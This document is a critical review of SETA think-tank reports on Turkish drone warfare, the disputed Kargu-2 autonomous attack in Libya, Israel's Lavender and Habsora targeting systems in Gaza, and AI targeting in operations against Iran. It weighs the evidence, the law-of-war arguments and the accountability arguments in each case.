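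Düz leaves out one reason Péria-Peigné gives for Turkey's heavy use of drones. After the failed coup of 2016, the government purged almost half of the air force's 600 operational pilots, and drones helped to fill the gap. Péria-Peigné adds that the government also used the purges to remove several officers who had criticised the reliability of the TB2's command link. His source for this second claim is Nordic Monitor, a site run by exiled Turkish journalists who oppose the government, so it needs some caution. If it's true, Turkish officers have had good reason to keep quiet about the drone's failures, and researchers who depend on official sources would be unlikely to hear of them.

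Ukraine used the TB2 against a much stronger enemy. In the first weeks after the invasion of February 2022, videos of TB2s hitting Russian armour, fuel convoys and air-defence systems spread on social media, surprising many analysts who had expected Russia to shoot the drones down quickly. The videos document individual strikes, but they are poor evidence of a success rate because Ukraine had no reason to publish footage of failed flights.

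SETA's 2022 report attributes the success mainly to Russian mistakes. Russian columns drove beyond the cover of their own air defences, units coordinated badly, and Russia made little use of its jammers, partly because they could disrupt its own communications. The TB2s were also small and quiet, and their crews flew them low, below the view of long-range radars. Flying low can bring a drone within reach of short-range missiles, which is consistent with Düz's earlier warning about low altitude, but in those weeks there were often none nearby.

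An army can correct most of these mistakes, and SETA's account stops in April 2022, before Russia had much time to do so. A year later, Péria-Peigné described the TB2 as a symbol of the war's early stages and put the life of a tactical drone in Ukraine at around ten sorties. If that holds for the TB2, each flight costs up to half a million dollars in aircraft alone. That cost may still be worth paying for an important target, but it rules out day-long patrols like those Turkey could fly over lightly armed opponents.

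### Strikes on the PKK

Turkey has used its drones longest against the PKK, which has had far weaker air defences than any of these armies. The TB2 carried out its first strike in September 2016, near Çukurca in the south-east, and according to the official account it killed or disabled five PKK members. Düz puts the total at 405 for the first two years of armed-drone operations.

Düz and Üzen examine the campaign in much more detail, using data from SETA's Terrorism Analysis Platform on operations between 2015 and September 2022. The platform relies heavily on statements by the interior and defence ministries, so its data can show patterns in what the government announced but not whether the announcements were true.

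| 2015 to September 2022 | Turkey | Syria | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operations | 7,627 | 560 | 2,444 |
| Operations by or with aircraft or drones | 801 | 77 | 1,474 |
| Operations against leaders | 394 | 45 | 107 |
| Leaders and experienced members "neutralised" | 1,106 | 153 | 249 |
| of these, by drone strikes | 21 | 47 | 77 |
| of these, in operations that drones supported | 193 | not given | 55 |

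"Neutralised" is the Turkish authorities' word. It includes people who surrendered or were captured as well as the dead.

Although the report is about killing from the air, drone strikes account for only 145 of the 1,508 leaders and experienced members in the table, or about a tenth. Drone-supported operations account for at least another 248. In Iraq, aircraft or drones took part in 60% of operations, but most of these were air operations, which the platform lists separately from drone strikes and which make up 53% of the Iraqi total. Drone strikes, drone-supported operations and the remaining air categories together make up only about 7%. Düz and Üzen therefore conclude that drones played a supporting role, while special forces and intelligence officers played the main one.

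Düz's treatment of single cases is less careful. In 2020 she cited the killing of İsmail Özden, a senior PKK figure, at Sinjar in Iraq in August 2018 as an example of the drones' "pinpoint" targeting. But F-16s and TB2s attacked his convoy together, and she doesn't establish which hit him.

A second dataset, which Düz also coordinates, covers 2015 to 2022 and includes 836 PKK members whom the authorities identified by name. Half were on none of the interior ministry's lists of wanted terrorists, 30% were on the grey list, which carries the lowest reward, and only 5% were on the red list, which carries the highest. The strikes and raids therefore reached mostly ordinary members, despite the report's emphasis on leaders. SETA doesn't share this dataset, so outsiders can't check the coding.

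The report's summary claims that drones "notably undermined" the PKK's ability to carry out attacks, but Düz and Üzen are less confident in their analysis, where they conclude that any fall in violence was short-term and local. When Turkey stepped up its operations in Iraq between 2019 and 2021, PKK attacks there also increased. Düz and Üzen first write that the evidence is insufficient to call this a reaction, then write that the data show the PKK responding with more attacks. The first reading is the sound one, because more Turkish troops in northern Iraq would also have given the PKK more people to attack, which could explain the increase even without any wish for revenge.

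The evidence that drones changed how PKK members lived is stronger. Former members described hiding in caves, standing still to avoid thermal cameras and sheltering under umbrellas. Most of them spoke after surrendering or being caught, and their accounts come mainly through Anadolu, the state news agency, so they had reason to say what the authorities wanted to hear. But other evidence supports their accounts. The PKK banned smartphones in August 2022, and its spokesman couldn't leave his hideout to meet a visiting American television correspondent. ZNetwork's *The Second Drone Age*, a reprint of an investigation by the American news site The Intercept, goes further and credits the drones with turning the conflict against the PKK.

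### Do precise strikes spare civilians?

Düz claimed in 2020 that better target acquisition reduces civilian casualties, citing a TRT item about a single "micro-surgical" operation. The mechanism is plausible, since a drone can watch someone for hours, its crew can wait until bystanders have gone, and a small missile does less damage than a large bomb.

Düz and Üzen describe a procedure built on this idea. Drones or agents on the ground detect a suspect, and analysts study the suspect's weapons, clothing and direction of travel. The drone then follows the target for several hours to several days, until the target moves away from civilians. Staff order the strike only after comparing the drone's data with agents' reports, and they write an assessment afterwards. The sources are a Turkish newspaper and general literature on targeting. The report doesn't include the rules themselves or any figure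 for how often the authorities called off a strike because civilians were present.

Testing the claim would require a count of civilians killed in Turkish strikes, which neither SETA publication has. *Remote Control* includes a table of civilian deaths from drone operations elsewhere, which Düz and Üzen took from the American think tank CSIS. Civilians made up roughly 2% to 6% of the dead in Somalia, 8% to 10% in Pakistan and more than a third in Libya. Such counts are rough, but they vary enough to suggest that a precise weapon doesn't by itself keep civilians safe. Whom the attacker treats as a target, how good the intelligence is and where the strike takes place matter at least as much.

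The way Turkey reports its strikes could also hide mistakes. If the authorities wrongly identify a civilian as a PKK member and announce the death, the platform will count that civilian as a neutralised terrorist. SETA's data can't show whether or how often this happens. To find out, an independent investigator would have to visit the strike sites, interview relatives and compare the names of the dead with the official statements.

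Crisis Group describes the general record of drone warfare as "littered with strikes gone awry", and there are disputed independent reports that Turkish drones exported to Ethiopia struck civilians. If these reports are right, they count against any claim that the technology itself prevents civilian deaths. They don't show how carefully Turkey's own crews work, because Ethiopian forces chose the targets.

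Civilians also face an indirect risk. Düz and Üzen cite research on other armed groups which found that killing leaders can make the survivors less selective and lead them to attack civilians more often. They believe this also applies to strikes on the PKK's leadership, but they don't check it against their own data on PKK attacks.

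## Case studies of autonomous weapons and AI targeting

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

STM's Kargu-2, a Turkish weapon, may have attacked in Libya without a person's order. It is a loitering munition with four rotors, roughly a consumer drone that carries explosives. An operator can fly it manually, or it can steer itself using machine vision, software that recognises objects in the camera image. STM has advertised that onboard algorithms let it attack fixed or moving targets, including people.

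The dispute over the Kargu-2 began with a few sentences by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigates breaches of the UN arms embargo. According to the panel, Khalifa Haftar's forces retreated after the Tripoli government launched an offensive in late March 2020. The panel says armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" then "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It adds that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

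The panel therefore states as fact that these weapons could attack without a link to an operator. It doesn't state that a Kargu-2 did so, because the word "or" leaves open which weapon made which attack. The same sentence also mentions "other loitering munitions" after the Kargu-2. These may include the Israeli-made Harpy, which homes in on radar signals by itself and which the panel lists among the weapons that reached the Tripoli government's side. The date of the attack is also uncertain. News reports placed it in March 2020, but the panel gives only the date the offensive began, and it first identified the transfer of Kargu-2s to Libya on 27 May. It holds Turkey responsible for that transfer, which broke the embargo.

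The panel's account of the offensive attributes no deaths to the Kargu-2. The claim that it killed people came from the press, which ran headlines about killer robots in mid-2021. More careful outlets, such as the American public broadcaster KPBS (2021), noted that the panel had not explicitly said the weapons killed anyone. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn wrote that it would be a historic first "if anyone was killed". Even a sceptical article in The Verge misread one passage, reporting that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from drones and autonomous weapons. The casualties in the panel's text are Pantsir air-defence systems. Rešlová reprinted the article in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

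It's also unclear how the panel knew. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* traced the claim to a footnote that cites one confidential source. But the footnote comes at the end of the paragraph, after a sentence about electronic jamming, and may support only that sentence. If so, the panel published no source for its claim about how the Kargu-2 was programmed. The only reference it gives at that point is to an infographic on the weapon.

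The experts quoted in The Verge interpreted this differently. Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" that the weapons used AI to choose targets. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could work that way, but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute any casualty to one weapon. Photographs of wreckage wouldn't show which mode was used, since, as Kallenborn observed, a Kargu-2 looks the same in both. An investigator would need the munition's software and mission records, or testimony from the people who launched it.

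### SETA's account and the Turkish denials

SETA's 2022 report covers the affair in two sentences. Düz writes that the panel "speculated" that Kargu-2s under the Tripoli government's command had attacked Haftar's forces, and that this might point to the first human casualty of an autonomous robot. She then reports STM's denial that the weapon can launch fully autonomous attacks. She dates the panel's report to June 2021, when the press was discussing it, although her footnote gives the correct date, 8 March.

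"Speculated" is a fair word for the claims about deaths, but the panel stated as fact how the weapon was programmed, though it published no evidence. Düz also leaves STM's denial untested, and other Turkish statements make it look weaker. According to Aviation Week, STM's website described an autonomous mode in which algorithms identify the target. İsmail Demir, then head of SSB, denied that the Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously, but he conceded more than STM did. "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field," he said, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. He argued that Turkey's armed forces always leave the final order to a human, which offers little assurance about weapons under Libyan command.

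STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, gave a more specific answer, reported by EurAsian Times from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei Asia. He said an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike. Cancelling requires a working radio link, but the panel claimed the weapon could attack without one. Both accounts can be true only if the Kargu-2 has more than one mode or its software changed between versions. Düz doesn't address this discrepancy.

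Düz is more interested in how AI will affect the speed of combat. Felix Woesner, a defence analyst in Berlin, told her that whoever acts faster "will dominate the battlefield", that Russia and China are developing fully autonomous weapons, and that other countries will have to adapt. He also expected attacks by swarms of autonomous loitering munitions to become common. Düz agrees that Turkey should adapt its strategy to these trends. She adds that drones suit difficult tasks because they remove "the miscalculation factor due to the human vulnerabilities", though three years later she argued nearly the opposite about Israel.

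### *Deadly Algorithms*

That later report is by Düz and Muhammed Sefa Koçakoğlu, a doctoral student in electrical engineering. It is an open-source study of Israeli military AI, from air defence to rifle sights, but its argument is based mainly on two systems, Habsora (also called the Gospel) and Lavender.

Düz and Koçakoğlu trace Habsora to 2019, when Israel set up a directorate to produce targets. In earlier wars, the air force had run out of targets within weeks. The directorate's staff combined satellite and drone images, social media posts and intercepted communications, and used AI to turn them into target profiles faster than analysts could.

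The account of how Lavender identifies suspected militants comes almost entirely from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call, two publications critical of the war. Before October 2023, according to these officers, the army had a few dozen senior human targets at a time, few enough for one person to check each. It then decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, regardless of rank. Lavender registered about 37,000 people as suspected militants. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of a few hundred and found that 90% had links to Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army then approved use of the lists without further checks on the underlying data. Users spent around 20 seconds on each name.

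The officers also said that tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a marked person came home, because people were easiest to find there. They said the army then bombed the house, often at night with the family inside. One officer said the army accepted up to 20 civilian deaths for each target, and in some cases up to 100. Israel has rejected the claim that it kept a "kill list".

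If the 90% accuracy rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake. The real number could be higher, because the sample was checked only for links to Hamas, which a person can have without being a fighter.

Düz and Koçakoğlu apply two rules of the law of war to this account. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. They argue that faster target selection leaves less room for human judgement, that Israel has broken both rules, and that it is no longer clear whether developers, commanders or governments should be held responsible for the deaths. They want the UN and other bodies to write new treaties and protocols.

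The paper's strongest argument is about proportionality. The rule requires a judgement about each attack, and a fixed allowance of 20 civilians for any target, however junior, replaces that judgement with a quota. This argument holds whether or not Lavender's output was accurate, but it depends on the officers' testimony, which outsiders can't check against Israeli records. The claim that Israel never distinguished among targets in its air strikes is weaker. The paper also concedes that measuring how well the targeting software works is "almost impossible" from public sources.

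### Are Habsora and Lavender autonomous weapons?

The paper answers this inconsistently. It classifies both systems as a "decision support system", although its summary claims that they even carry out strikes autonomously. It is similarly inconsistent about the Harop loitering munition. The introduction says the Harop attacks autonomously, while the section on the weapon explains that an operator controls it remotely and picks the target. The paper also calls it "a high possibility" that AI carries out strikes on Lavender's targets by itself, but gives no source.

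*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), offers a clearer test based on what happens after a mistake. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it. The same mistake by a decision-support system does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it. By this test, Habsora and Lavender are decision-support systems, because people approved the names, chose the bombs and flew the aircraft.

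SIPRI adds a qualification that supports Düz and Koçakoğlu's argument. Speed, combined with automation bias (trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement), can reduce the operator to passively approving what the software produces, which makes it an autonomous weapon in practice. An operator who spends twenty seconds on each name without looking at the underlying data comes close to that description. Düz made a similar argument in her column on "decision automation". However, the report has no evidence on how often users rejected a name.

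The label determines which rules would help. In 2021 the ICRC proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that target people, ban those whose effects users can't predict, and regulate the rest. A Kargu-2 that picked out and attacked soldiers by itself would fall under the first ban. None of these rules would cover Lavender, because a person formally approves each strike. The mandate of the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has the same limit, and SIPRI found no multilateral forum devoted to decision support. SIPRI sees a case for adding decision-support systems to the existing talks, for starting a separate process and for doing nothing specific. Düz and Koçakoğlu call for treaties on "AI-based weapons systems" in general, which leaves unclear whether the treaties would cover the software they object to most.

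### Who is responsible?

Düz and Koçakoğlu connect the problem of assigning blame to technological determinism, the idea that technology drives events and people have limited control over them. In their view, AI systems in Gaza have become independent actors, and the law does not make clear whether programmers, commanders or ministers should be held accountable.

Their own evidence suggests the opposite. People decided to target the lowest ranks, to stop checking the data, to strike homes and to accept 20 civilian deaths. If the officers' account is right, an investigator would start with whoever signed those orders, without needing a new theory of machine responsibility. SIPRI takes the established legal view that responsibility can't pass from people to a machine.

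Developers, data analysts and officers all contribute to the system's output, and possibly none of them can explain why it marked a particular person. This makes it harder to prove what an individual knew, which matters more for a single mistaken strike than for a policy that applied to thousands of people.

The paper also considers how far developers and commanders would be "charged" if Israel lost the genocide case that South Africa brought in December 2023. They wouldn't be charged in that case, because the International Court of Justice, which is hearing it, rules on the responsibility of states and doesn't try individuals.

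### The war against Iran

Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *The Iran case and evolution of AI in battlefield operations*, extends the argument to the American and Israeli operations against Iran. She rejects the phrase "the first AI war" because armies had already tested these methods in Ukraine and Gaza. On the American side, she describes the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built with technology from Anthropic. It combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data, ranks targets, and suggests a weapon and a legal justification for each strike.

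She reports that the attackers hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that operators often had ten seconds to review each one. She concludes from this that the human role has shrunk to validating the machine's recommendation.

The figure of a thousand targets in a day doesn't establish that reviewers spent only ten seconds on each. That rate is one target every 86 seconds, so ten reviewers working around the clock could spend more than 14 minutes on each. Planners may also have prepared much of the list before the war began. Ten-second reviews are possible, but they need separate evidence, such as logs or testimony, and the column cites no source for them.

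Her claim that the Gospel had a 10% error rate in Gaza also looks wrong, probably because she confused it with Lavender. Düz and Koçakoğlu give Lavender's accuracy as 90%. Lavender marks people as targets, whereas the Gospel mainly proposes buildings.

Two of her examples concern mistakes. A strike on a school in Minab killed hundreds of civilians, and she attributes it to outdated intelligence. In Tehran, a public park may have been put on a target list because its name contained the word "Police". The Tehran mistake, if it happened, is one that software is prone to and a person who knew the city would probably catch. The Minab strike reveals less about AI because analysts working from an old file could have made the same mistake, although a fast system gives them less time to notice that the file is old.

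Shkurti Özdemir predicts that AI will become harder to limit as armies use it more, because states rarely give up an advantage in battle. She thinks governments will keep talking about human oversight while they automate further. The record so far mostly fits her prediction. The UN's expert group dates from 2016, and nine years later SIPRI still described states as debating how to respond. The ICRC did see views converging in 2021, and states have opened two further tracks for discussion since 2023, but more talks are compatible with what she predicts. Only a binding rule that a major military power accepted would count clearly against it.

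### Turkish and Israeli weapons compared

| | Kargu-2 in Libya | Lavender in Gaza |
|---|---|---|
| Function | attacks targets, and may be able to choose them | marks people for others to attack |
| Main evidence | UN panel, with no clear published source | six Israeli officers, through journalists |
| Official reply | STM and SSB deny autonomous attacks | the army rejects the claim of a "kill list" |
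| Known scale | no figure for attacks or deaths | about 37,000 people marked |
| Treatment by SETA's authors | two sentences, ending with the denial | a central case in a 70-page report, which sets the denial aside |

A researcher with limited time could reasonably spend far more of it on Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza than on the Kargu-2. Israel used Lavender on a vast scale in a war with enormous civilian losses, and people who worked with it have described how it was used. Nobody has shown that a Kargu-2 killed anyone without an operator's order.

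If the panel is right, the Kargu-2 is much closer to a true autonomous weapon than Lavender is, which is a reason to examine it more closely. The fairest comparison is with Israeli loitering munitions. Düz and Koçakoğlu rely on press reports and the manufacturer's product page when they write that the FireFly, a three-kilogram Israeli munition, can find and attack targets without its operator. STM advertised something similar for the Kargu-2, but Düz accepted the company's denial. *Deadly Algorithms* records no such denial from the FireFly's maker, but STM's denial conflicted with its own advertising, which called for a follow-up question.

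*Deadly Algorithms* does not discuss any Turkish weapons, mostly because it is a report on Gaza. But its opening chapter also covers military AI in the United States, China and Russia. It criticises American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen for relying on "kill lists" and poor data, and adds that remote warfare tends to escape democratic oversight. The chapter omits Turkey's long campaign against the PKK, although Düz knows that campaign better than almost anyone. It raises the same questions, and Turkey's interior ministry keeps colour-coded lists of wanted people as part of it.

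Shkurti Özdemir's article on Turkey's 2026 AI strategy has a similar gap. It doesn't address human review, which is central to her column on Iran.

SETA can therefore easily defend giving Gaza and the Kargu-2 different amounts of attention, but not holding them to different standards of proof. To apply the Gaza standard to the Kargu-2, a SETA researcher would ask STM which software it supplied and whether the weapon can complete an attack after losing its link. The researcher would also ask who launched the munitions in Libya and under what orders. SETA is better placed than most foreign institutes to ask these questions.

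### Turkey's position at the UN

The Turkish government set out its own view in 2025 in its *Submission of views on the Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace*. It expects AI to make target identification more precise and so reduce the risk to civilians, much as Düz argued about drones in 2020. It also warns of bias, misuse and design flaws, and wants human control and accountability to stay central. It acknowledges that responsibility "could be uncertain" if a system causes civilian deaths. It suggests that states consider registration systems that make decisions traceable, and that they clarify in national and international law who is ultimately responsible.

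These are sensible proposals, and an investigator of the Kargu-2 would need this kind of decision record. The submission promises support for "standards for the responsible use" of military AI and autonomous weapons. It doesn't call for a treaty or a ban, and it doesn't name any country or conflict.

Düz and Koçakoğlu go further than their government on treaties, which is some evidence that SETA's authors don't simply repeat official policy, but they go only about as far as it does on a ban. They describe the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which has sought to outlaw fully autonomous weapons since 2013, and note that some states favour a ban while others point to the military advantages, but they don't take a side. They also don't mention that the campaign had used a Turkish weapon to make its case. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* presented the Kargu-2 affair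 as the first time a UN report had noted the use of autonomous weapons. A ban broad enough to satisfy the campaign could restrict a product that Turkey makes, whereas new rules on decision support would, for now, mainly affect the Israeli and American systems that SETA's authors criticise.
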